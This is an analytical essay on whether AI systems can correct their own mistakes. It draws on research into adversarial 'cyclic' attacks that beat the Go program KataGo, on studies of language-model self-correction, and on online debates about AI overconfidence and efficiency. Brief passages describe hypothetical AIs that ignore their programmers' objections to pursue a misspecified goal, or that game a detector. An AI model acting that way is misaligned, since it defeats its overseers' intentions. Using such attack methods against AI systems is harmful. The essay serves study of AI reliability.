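Benthall concludes that an AI can't set off an intelligence explosion by changing its algorithms alone, though he calls his argument "not a decisive" one. The argument is strong against self-correction by pure thought but weak against an AI that runs experiments, because the supply of data is the factor he doesn't limit.

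His claim about the prior is partly true by definition, since he uses "prior" to mean whatever the learner has not learned from data. A real AI's starting beliefs come mostly from earlier learning, which it can re-examine. If the laboratory AI noticed that its certainty about B came from thirty copies of one report, it could count the report once and lose nearly all of that certainty without running a trial.

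Whether an AI would notice that a belief is mistaken depends on the beliefs it already has. In his essay "Inductive Bias", MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that every learner needs some tendency to expect certain patterns. This tendency speeds up learning if the patterns occur. If they don't, the learner will learn more slowly, not at all, or in the wrong direction. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether a learner with a bad prior could ever recognise a better one, since it can judge only by its own prior.

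Suppose the AI measures a forecast by its surprise, the number of bits by which the forecast underrated what turned out to be true. It compares its own forecast, which puts the odds at a billion to one against B being good, with an alternative that gives even odds. If B is poor, the surprise is almost zero for its own forecast and one bit for the alternative. If B is good, the surprise is 29.9 bits for its own forecast and still one bit for the alternative. The AI is almost sure that B is poor, so it expects its own forecast to do better by nearly a full bit. An AI with any coherent prior will likewise expect no other prior to do better, because the extra surprise it expects from switching is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

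An AI can escape this if its beliefs are not fully coherent, and the beliefs of real systems never are. It may believe both that B is certainly poor and that repeated reports should count only once, and noticing the conflict gives it a reason to change. It can also check how often it has been wrong before. Suppose it finds that one in a thousand of the things it once thought a billion to one certain turned out to be false. If it has no reason to think B is different, it should raise its probability that B is good to about one in a thousand. It would then need about 13 trials, instead of 39, to reach even odds. Testing B could also be worthwhile if the result would affect about 1,500 later trials, instead of 1.5 billion.

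In the first step of Hume's regress, a reasoner consults the history of its own mistakes. Hume feared that the regress would lead to the loss of all belief, but this first step is one of the most useful corrections for an overconfident learner. A learner with a bad enough prior, however, would misread that history too.

### Knowing that one is fallible

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a truly capable AI would routinely correct its own mistaken beliefs. He accused pessimists about AI of assuming what he called the doctrine of logical infallibility. In the LessWrong thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, he describes an AI that reaches a conclusion, encounters evidence that the conclusion is unsound, and can't consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong. He thinks such an AI would make so many foolish mistakes as it developed that it would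 never learn enough about the world to outsmart people.

This is plausible as a claim about beliefs, since an AI that never doubted its conclusions would keep many errors that its competitors removed. But an AI can know that it is fallible without knowing which of its beliefs are wrong. If it has a thousand beliefs and is 99% sure of each, it should expect about ten to be false, but it still has to test them to find out which ten. The problems of cost, danger and shared error still apply to those tests.

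Other people in the thread replied that the pessimists had never assumed an infallible AI. Their standard example was an AI with the goal of making humans happy, which decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's feelings of reward. When people protest, the AI believes them and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. These revised beliefs are correct, but they give it no reason to stop, because its goal is still to make humans happy and not to do what its programmers want.

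Loosemore answered that he had a similar AI in mind. It recognises that its plan is foolish, but its programming compels it to go ahead anyway, and he thought that such a design made no sense. One participant pointed out that this is no longer a doctrine of infallibility, since the AI is not wrong about anything. Another noted that designers could make an AI's goal depend on what its programmers tell it, so that it could discover that it had misunderstood them and would then change its behaviour.

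The reply's distinction between doubt about beliefs and doubt about goals seems right. Suppose the chemists want a pure product, but give the laboratory AI the goal of making the detector report as many successes as possible. The AI might learn that the detector counts a by-product as a success, and that the chemists would be dismayed to find it. Both beliefs would be correct, but the AI would still choose the catalyst that makes the most by-product.

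## How well existing AI systems correct their own errors

A system's checks may share its errors, and only experiments can show how often real systems have this problem. The board game Go is a good test because a program can play against itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them.

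KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, learned by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits" to positions. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the moves that came out best in the search and its estimates match who actually won. Every game therefore tests KataGo's predictions, and failed predictions drive the changes, as they should under the optimistic claim.

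Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its internal numbers. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game by passing while it was behind on points. After they added a hand-written rule to prevent this, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

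They then trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training had taken. It induces KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then encloses the ring and captures it. This is the cyclic attack, and it also works against KataGo without the hand-written rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
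| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only fifty games, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Search clearly helps but doesn't solve the problem, likely in part because it relies on the same network that misjudges the rings.

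In games against an AI trained to beat it, the Go program KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose, often until one move before its stones were captured. The attacking AI is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying that AI's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help.

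Self-play probably missed this weakness because KataGo always played against a copy of itself. The copy misjudged rings in the same way, so nothing led it to aim for them. The games produced an enormous amount of data, but very little of it was relevant to this mistake.

### Training against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacking program soon lost nearly every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained that program further against one of the new networks, the program won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones.

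In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One was the developers' own, after KataGo had received at least twice as much of this training. In another, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. They then trained new attackers against each defended system.

| Defended version of KataGo | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
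|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' network, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Developers' network, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Developers' network, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After the nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

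In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from taking one back. Training the separate attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Cyclic attacks beat that program too, so the type of network is less likely to have caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead.

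After the arms race, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against, and new attackers had more trouble beating it when it searched deeply. But it did not learn the general lesson that rings are vulnerable, which human amateurs learn easily. Attackers could beat it again by changing the size of the ring or the group of stones inside it.

These results concern networks from 2022 to May 2024, and later versions of KataGo may resist the attack better. They still show that a system can be far above human level on average and keep a serious weakness that its own practice doesn't reveal. Go enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness until an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo exposed it.

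### Language models that review their own answers

KataGo at least gets the result of each game it plays. A language model usually gets no such result after answering a question, so if someone asks it to check its work, it can use only its own judgement. Correcting an answer this way is called intrinsic self-correction, while external self-correction uses tests, data or other checkers.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point for research on intrinsic self-correction. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The paper compares this with a version that stopped as soon as the answer matched an answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

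| Model and questions | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Every score fell without the answer key and rose with it, but much of the gain came from the key itself. The common-sense questions have five options each. Someone who started with GPT-3.5's answers and guessed among the remaining options whenever the key showed an answer was wrong would, on average, fix half of the mistakes in two tries and reach 87.9%.

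A little algebra shows why unaided review is hard to get right. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The review changes the share of right answers by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s,$$

so it helps only if

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A review raises a model's accuracy only if the chance of repairing a wrong answer, divided by the chance of spoiling a right one, exceeds the odds that the first answer was right. A more accurate model must therefore be more selective in its corrections. For GPT-4 on school mathematics, the odds that the first answer was right are about 21 to 1, so a review would have to be about 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to break even.

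Having copies of a model debate one another improved accuracy less than a simple vote did. On school mathematics problems, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, got 83.0% right, while a simple vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%. The vote was still wrong about 12% of the time. If the errors in the nine answers had been independent, a majority would have been wrong less than 4% of the time.

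Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from poor initial instructions. When the task was to write text using a list of required concepts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But when they put the full instructions in the first request, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

### The same error under a different label

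A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished these explanations by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. For example, one model ended its answer right after the planted claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but pointed out the mistake when the same claim was in the user's message.

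Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of errors corrected in the model's own answer}}{\text{share of the same errors corrected in the user's message}}.$$

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to write out long reasoning before answering. For every 100 errors a model corrected in a user's message, it corrected only about 35 when the same errors appeared in its own answer. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in competition mathematics. Two closed models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

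Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached the right answer in 79.3% of cases, up from 4.5%, so the models already had the knowledge to correct these errors. Two small models also corrected more of their own errors when Tsui directly shifted their internal activity towards the pattern that appears when an error comes from the user. Adding "Wait" barely shifts the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

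These were planted errors, however, and models have more trouble catching errors they made themselves. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had the knowledge to catch at least that many, and possibly more, but the result suggests that models would miss most of their natural errors even when the errors were attributed to someone else. This makes sense, because a model's own mistakes usually come from what it has learned, whereas a planted error may conflict with everything else it has learned.

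In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of a range of open models. The models often corrected these errors, sometimes explicitly and sometimes without comment, even without training for long reasoning. The study found more frequent correction than Tsui did, but both suggest that ordinary models already have more ability to correct themselves than they usually show.

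Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether labelling a false claim as coming from a different source affects how often nine models reject it. They left a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word in a message labelled as coming from the user, a tool or the system's memory. The most effective label raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve settings. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the rate on mathematics problems rose from zero to 87% when the copy was labelled as memory.

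Repetition can't explain most of the effect, because a second copy of the claim labelled as a tool's output raised Llama's rejection rate by only 3 points. However, Chen and colleagues counted explicit rejections, not right answers. Models often worked out the right answer without saying that the claim was false, so relabelling made errors more visible without necessarily improving the final answers. Each setting also had only 30 problems, and none of the models dates from 2026.

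Labelling the claim "catalyst B is poor" as a colleague's message would not have helped the laboratory AI either, because it would have compared the claim with its own beliefs and agreed. Labels can help a model catch mistakes it already knows enough to recognise, but a false belief absorbed in training is part of what the model checks claims against.

### Starting a fresh session

A model can also review its work in a new session, where it can't see the conversation that produced the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

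| How the model reviewed its work | Planted errors found, out of five | Other problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same session | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Twice, in the same session | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| In a fresh session, with the original request | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| In a fresh session, with only the finished work | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The fresh session with only the finished work clearly beat two reviews in the same session on a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. But it was not significantly better than a single review in the same session. An early version of the study claimed that it was, and Song withdrew the claim after finding problems with the records. An AI session had transcribed the reviews into files, and for one run, 92% of the descriptions also appeared in the script that wrote those files. Song could not confirm that the reviews were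 genuine and excluded the run. With that run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than the single review.

A leading model of early 2026 found fewer than a third of the planted errors with every review method, which is more striking than the differences between the methods. The automatic scoring may be too harsh, since it matched reports to errors by line number and shared words, and some of the "other problems" may have been real. Even so, the model was far from reliable at finding its own mistakes.

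### Whether stronger models make more stubborn errors

As models improve, the errors they still make may be harder for them to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) claims to have found this pattern by testing three models on 500 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, got 30 problems wrong and corrected 5 of them (17%) when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of its 168 errors (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%).

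With only 30 errors from the strongest model, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The gap was wider when the models had three rounds of review, in which DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors, Claude 61% and GPT-3.5 68%. Li's explanation is that weak models make more arithmetic slips, which a second attempt can fix, while strong models' errors more often come from misunderstanding the problem. That is plausible, but the models sorted the errors into types and may have done it badly. Any mistakes in the answer key would also account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. All three models are old by the standards of 2026, so the study doesn't show how well today's models correct their errors.

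Even if the claim is true, the practical loss might be small, because a strong model has few errors left to correct. The greater danger is that a review will change right answers to wrong ones. Li tested only answers already known to be wrong, so the figures don't measure this. At DeepSeek's accuracy of 94% and repair rate of 17%, a review would introduce more errors than it fixed if it spoiled more than about 1% of the right answers. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is about 13%.

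Li also found that noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, but corrected 29% when asked to check and try again. It seems to have fixed many of them by solving the problem again from scratch.

### Feedback from outside the model

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a model's approval of its own answer indicates that the answer is right. Claude 3 Haiku approved about 90% of its wrong answers, so even if it approved every right one, the ratio would be only 1/0.9, or about 0.15 bits of evidence. By comparison, if 95% of correct programs but only 5% of faulty ones passed a set of unit tests, which run a program on examples with known results, passing would provide 4.2 bits.

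Repeating a weak check may not make up the difference. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, offers a theoretical argument for this. Let G be a model's answer, T whether it is right, S the model's verdict on it, and Z the blind spots shared by the model as author and as reviewer. Suppose that, once you know G and Z, the verdict tells you nothing more about whether the answer is right. Then

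$$I(T; S \mid G) \le I(T; Z \mid G),$$

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The verdict can't reveal more about the answer than the blind spots do. Under a similar assumption, the same limit applies to any number of reviews together, so a model that approves its answer ten times may have little more reason for confidence than after the first approval.

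Brilliant says that this depends on the assumption and that the limit may be high. The assumption fails for a checker with its own access to the truth. A proof checker applies fixed rules to each step, and a test run depends on what the program does. In the laboratory, a reliable detector provides this kind of check. All of these checks can still miss errors. Unit tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a proof checker can't establish whether a theorem answers the question the user had in mind.

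Language models often make the same mistakes, so one model is not a fully independent check on another. Brilliant cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More capable models tended to share more errors.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 methods of self-correction on about 100 questions from each of several collections. One method, Reflexion, has a model write notes on what went wrong before it tries again. Tie and colleagues ran it with and without outside tools, such as a search engine. The table gives the average change across models, in percentage points.

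| Questions | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from several documents | −11.2 | +7.2 |
| Common sense | −16.1 | +2.3 |
| School mathematics | −18.8 | +3.4 |
| Harder mathematics | −10.1 | +6.2 |
| Graduate-level science | +0.7 | +8.3 |

CRITIC, another method that used tools, lowered the school mathematics score by 9 points. Some methods without tools did well, contrary to what Huang and colleagues had found. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised the science score from 18.6% to 40.7%. But those science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower starting score suggests a problem with how the models first answered, and part of the gain may come from fixing it.

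### What training has gained

The clearest improvement in unaided self-correction has come from training. Tsui counted words that often signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in the data that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In most ordinary collections, the typical example had none. People who write answers for models to imitate leave out their false starts. In two collections generated by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

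Tsui then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, but the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a general habit. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

A model with no blind spot can still fail to correct its errors. After its training, the small model corrected 62% of the trivial errors in its own answers but only 23% of those in the hardest set. It corrected only 30% of that set even when the errors were in the user's message, so most of its remaining failures there came from being unable to solve the problems. Tie and colleagues also found that extra rounds of correction added little for DeepSeek-V3, which already had such habits built in.

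This success also depends partly on outside feedback during training. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding them when the final answer matches an answer key. Over many problems, this favours lines of reasoning that go back and fix mistakes, and the model can then correct itself without a key. This works well for mathematics and code, where developers have plenty of answer keys. It is less clear how far the habit carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

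### AI agents as experimenters

To learn by experiment, an AI must choose tests that could prove it wrong and change its confidence by the right amount after seeing the results. None of these self-correction experiments measured either ability directly.

Researchers might use Bayes' rule to detect beliefs that resist evidence. A Bayesian learner can't expect its own probability for a hypothesis to rise, a property used in the proof of Doob's theorem. Suppose an AI agent begins a hundred investigations 70% confident in its favoured hypothesis and ends them 85% confident on average. If about 85 of the hypotheses turn out to be true, the agent was too cautious at the start. If only 60 do, it has been reading the results as more favourable than they were, and researchers could call its beliefs entrenched. An agent would show this second pattern if it chose only tests its hypothesis was likely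 to pass and took each pass as strong support.

A simpler requirement is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models, including several leading ones from mid-2026, on three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match the answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 was 88% confident on average and right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was 67% confident and right 94% of the time. Five of the six models were not right more often when they were more confident.

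This is weak evidence about calibration in general. Lee chose the answers because they went against expectation, with the youngest writer sounding the most formal. If formal writing usually does come from older people, a model could be well calibrated on ordinary texts and still do badly on these. After Lee revealed the right answers, DeepSeek V4 attributed its mistakes to its own stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. That insight could not help it in later sessions, because each began with no memory of the last. An AI that learns by experiment would need some way to keep what it learns.

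## What follows for the claim that AI will be reliably superhuman

KataGo plays Go far better than any human, yet a person who has studied the cyclic attack can predict that it will misjudge its rings, and can usually beat it. Whether that makes it "reliably superhuman" depends on what the phrase means. It can mean at least four things, which are easiest to tell apart in the laboratory:

| Claim | What it would mean for the laboratory AI |
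|---|---|
| Superhuman on average | It chooses the better catalyst more often than chemists do |
| Epistemically efficient | No chemist can say in advance which way its estimates are wrong |
| Reliable | It is rarely wrong on any kind of task it attempts |
| Infallible | It is never wrong |

No learner whose evidence depends on chance can be infallible. The AI that started with an open mind about catalyst B gave up on B after three failures in a row. It had reasoned correctly and still chose the worse catalyst.

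At the other end of the table, programs are already superhuman on average at Go and many other tasks, and neither misspecification nor dogmatic priors prevent that. The dispute is about the two claims in between, and an AI can satisfy either without the other. Once the laboratory AI has learned that B succeeds in 80% of trials, no chemist with the same information can improve on its forecast. But if it has to say whether the next trial will succeed, its best answer is "yes", which will be wrong a fifth of the time. Conversely, an AI might err on only one task in 10,000, but if it always errs in the same recognisable situation, a person could learn to predict the error.

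### Errors that nobody could predict

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, in Arbital's definition, if you can't predict the direction of its errors. To put this in symbols, let y be the quantity in question, q the agent's estimate of it, and I everything you know, including q. The agent is efficient relative to you if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y - q \mid I\,] = 0.$$

Suppose you make your own estimate h from what you know. Since you can't predict y − q, it is uncorrelated with the difference between the two estimates, and so

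$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-h)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-q)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(q-h)^2\right].$$

If you depart from the agent's estimate, you therefore increase your average squared error by the average squared distance between the two estimates. If the AI gives B an 80% chance and a chemist with no better information gives it 60%, the AI's average squared error is 0.16 per trial and the chemist's is 0.20. When the AI still gave B a 30% chance, it was not efficient relative to a chemist who knew the true rate, because he could predict that its forecasts would be 50 points too low on average.

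Arbital mainly compares an efficient AI to the prices of heavily traded shares. Anyone who claims they can repeatedly predict 10% monthly moves in the shares of the largest American companies is almost certainly mistaken. Prices can still be badly wrong, and sometimes fall sharply when investors find out, but people can't reliably predict when. Arbital would be as suspicious of someone who claimed to out-guess an efficient AI as of an uncle who boasts that he predicted a rise in General Motors shares.

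The chess comparison concerns actions. An agent is *instrumentally* efficient relative to you if you can't think of a better way for it to achieve its goals. An ordinary player who thinks a modern chess program's move looks foolish should conclude that he has missed something. Arbital limits this comparison to players with no special expertise, and grants that an apparent mistake by even the best chess programs may be a real one.

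Companies are not efficient in either sense. Arbital observes that a firm's share price often jumps after it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. The investors couldn't make money by correcting the firm's mistake, so it persisted. Share prices are harder to beat because anyone who finds an error in one can profit by trading on it, and the trade shrinks the error. Efficiency therefore takes more than intelligence, because something has to both find the errors and be able to remove them. Self-play found and removed most of KataGo's mistakes, but it missed the ones that KataGo's copies shared.

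A commenter on Arbital's page offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that an AI would correct any bias it knew about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If humans could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and it would already have corrected it. Therefore, humans could not predict any of the remaining errors.

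The assumption about known biases is sound for a simple estimate. An AI that knows its temperature forecasts run 2 degrees high can subtract 2. But the assumption is less safe for systems that don't always use what they know when they need it. A person who knew about the blind spot Tsui measured in language models could have predicted errors that the models had the knowledge to avoid.

The assumption about leftover errors is weaker, because the proof requires the AI to predict every error that people can, not just more errors than they can. Suppose an AI makes a thousand errors and can predict 950 of them, while people can predict only 100. If the two abilities are independent, people can still predict about five of the 50 errors that the AI can't. To predict every error that people can, the AI would need every useful hypothesis and every relevant fact that they have. Arbital itself notes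 that people could out-predict an agent if the truth sometimes lay in their hypothesis space and outside the agent's.

One could define superintelligence to include all of this. The proof would then be valid, but it would not show whether anyone will build such an AI, or whether an AI that learns by experiment will become one.

Telling the AI what it has missed may not help either. If a chemist who has tested B reports his result, the laboratory AI will explain it away as it did the doubtful detector's readings. The AI becomes efficient relative to him only if it gives his report the weight it deserves.

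### How much depends on efficiency

Another commenter on the page objects that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. People usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and this commenter doesn't see the safety problem or the economic value changing suddenly when a system becomes smarter in every way. The commenter thinks efficiency would be enough to produce many interesting consequences, but that almost none of them require it. In this view, it determines only how hard it would be for people to contribute anything useful. The commenter adds that assuming an AI is better at everything makes the safety problem easier, and is willing to start by assuming efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

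The reply in the thread defends the assumption that an AI is efficient as a quick way to answer people who say it will believe or do something when a human can easily see a better alternative. The reply also calls the assumption very plausible given enough cognitive power, but concedes that it is often stronger than the conclusion needs. It claims that an AI that is efficient in no domain can't matter, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

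That last claim doesn't fit the evidence from Go, where a program was superhuman without being efficient relative to everyone. The objection to relying on efficiency seems right. A program doesn't have to be free of predictable errors in chemistry, let alone history, to design a dangerous virus. So showing that advanced AI won't be efficient would not show that it is harmless, and people who expect AI to be very powerful don't have to prove that it will be efficient.

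### Whether a capable AI would notice that it was overconfident

Overconfidence is a good test case because it is a predictable error that an AI could in principle detect from its own record. In *Tim Hua's Shortform* on LessWrong, Hua argues that it is a neglected danger. Even without bad goals, the first AI systems able to transform society might build a superintelligence, or set up new institutions, that they wrongly believed were safe. Researchers who examined such a system's internal workings might find nothing wrong, because the system would not know that it was overconfident.

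Hua's preferred remedy is to train AI systems to seek the truth as scientists do, perhaps using forecasting as a test. He doubts that there are enough forecasting questions to train on and worries that a good forecaster may still misjudge its own work.

A commenter called JG replied that the kind of AI worth fearing would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct it. JG argued that building a superintelligence takes a great deal of learning from mistakes, so an AI that could do it would be unlikely to miss such a simple one. JG also thought the correction was "basically free", because the AI would just lower whatever confidence it would otherwise have had.

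The arithmetic supports JG where outcomes are easy to check. Suppose an AI says it is 99% sure of each of a hundred claims, and ten turn out to be false. If its confidence were justified, ten or more would be false in about one of every 13 million such sets of claims. The AI could then treat "99%" as "90%" in future, counting its evidence as 3.2 bits instead of 6.6.

FS, who argued the other side, did not claim that the first dangerous AIs would be unable to notice their overconfidence. FS doubted that they could fix it without losing other abilities, and pointed out that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. FS also gave a recipe for calibrating an AI on any one class of questions, such as how likely a patient with a given symptom is to have a given test result:

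1. Collect past cases for which the answers are known.
2. Have the AI answer them, and look for systematic biases in the whole set and in particular subsets.
3. Build a correction that takes a question and the AI's first estimate and returns an adjusted estimate.

FS then described circumstances in which an AI capable enough to be dangerous would still be worse calibrated than people. The answers might be harder for the AI to obtain than for humans, for instance because it sees less well. People might notice that some questions form a distinct group when the AI doesn't, as when they spot an odd patch in an animated heat map. Or the AI might never have thought calibration on a subject was worth the effort. FS expected that to be true of most subjects, and to matter when a change in the world suddenly made a neglected question important.

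JG accepted that an early dangerous AI might do worse than people in some fields, but replied that this would not be *general* overconfidence. An AI could detect a general tendency from many kinds of experiment, but poor predictions in a field with little feedback are a different problem, which JG said he had never meant to include.

JG and FS both thought that a capable AI would probably notice if it was overconfident about everything, but that it might be wrong about subjects where it rarely learned the answer. JG also agreed that the first AI capable of causing a catastrophe needn't be superhuman at everything, and that its likely failings deserve some research. They disagreed about how likely a competent AI is to learn slowly from its mistakes. FS gave about a 30% chance that the first AIs able to do things like engineer organisms or build their own successors would need far more examples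 than humans do, and so would be much worse at learning from mistakes. JG thought this would be surprising in an AI that succeeded at so much else. He also thought that research aimed at the first dangerous AI would soon lose its value, since others with different weaknesses would follow.

A simple example suggests that whether an AI is overconfident in general or only on some subjects matters more than whether correction takes no effort. Suppose an AI assigns 99% confidence to 1,000 claims. Of these, 900 concern familiar chemistry, and 99% of them are true. The other 100 concern effects that take decades to appear, and only 60% of them are true. About 95% of all the claims are true, so the AI might lower its confidence to 95% on all of them. It would then be too cautious about chemistry and still badly overconfident about the distant effects. In practice it would lower its confidence even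 less, because the results for the distant effects would not have arrived and its record in chemistry would match its stated 99%.

Human science is evidence against JG's view that a competent reasoner would correct even the general tendency. Physicists had decades of records showing that their stated uncertainties were too small, and Bailey still found the problem in 2016. Physicists are among the most capable people, and their field produced nuclear weapons. An AI could keep better records and apply a correction more consistently, but it would need a reason to do so, and the physicists' example suggests that high ability alone doesn't provide one.

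Overconfidence also does the most harm when experience comes too late to correct it. Suppose an action gains 1 unit if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails. An AI that estimates the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000 expects to gain about 0.9 units, so it acts. If the risk is really 1 in 100, it loses about 9 units on average. It can learn the true risk by acting repeatedly, but an irreversible failure may leave nobody to learn from it.

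Another commenter in the thread complained that people say "overconfident" when they mean "incorrect". The commenter thought that if everybody who builds AI became a little less sure of everything, their decisions about safety would hardly change, because their mistakes are more specific. Similarly, the laboratory AI's belief about B is a single error among what may be thousands of sound beliefs, so even a perfect adjustment to its overall confidence might leave it avoiding B.

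### Harder tasks and the gap between trying and succeeding

Some people who expect superintelligent AI also expect it to keep making mistakes. They argue that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts, and that anyone learns it mostly by trying and failing. Stored knowledge can reduce the number of failures, but most of it came from somebody's earlier attempts, and an AI that tries something radically new will have no such record to consult. However capable it becomes, there will always be harder tasks that it attempts but can't yet do dependably.

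Researchers can measure a gap of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Most of the tasks involve software.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* reported that the model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. In February 2026, the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. So Opus 4.6 could finish tasks of nearly two working days half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about an hour. A correction to the method in March 2026 lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, which brought Opus 4.6's 50% horizon down to about 12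 hours.

The horizons come from an S-shaped curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four. On the February figures, Opus 4.6 needs tasks about 14 times shorter to achieve this. If the same curve held for very short tasks, another fourfold increase in the odds, to 94%, would require tasks of four and a half minutes, and 99% success would require tasks of about nine seconds.

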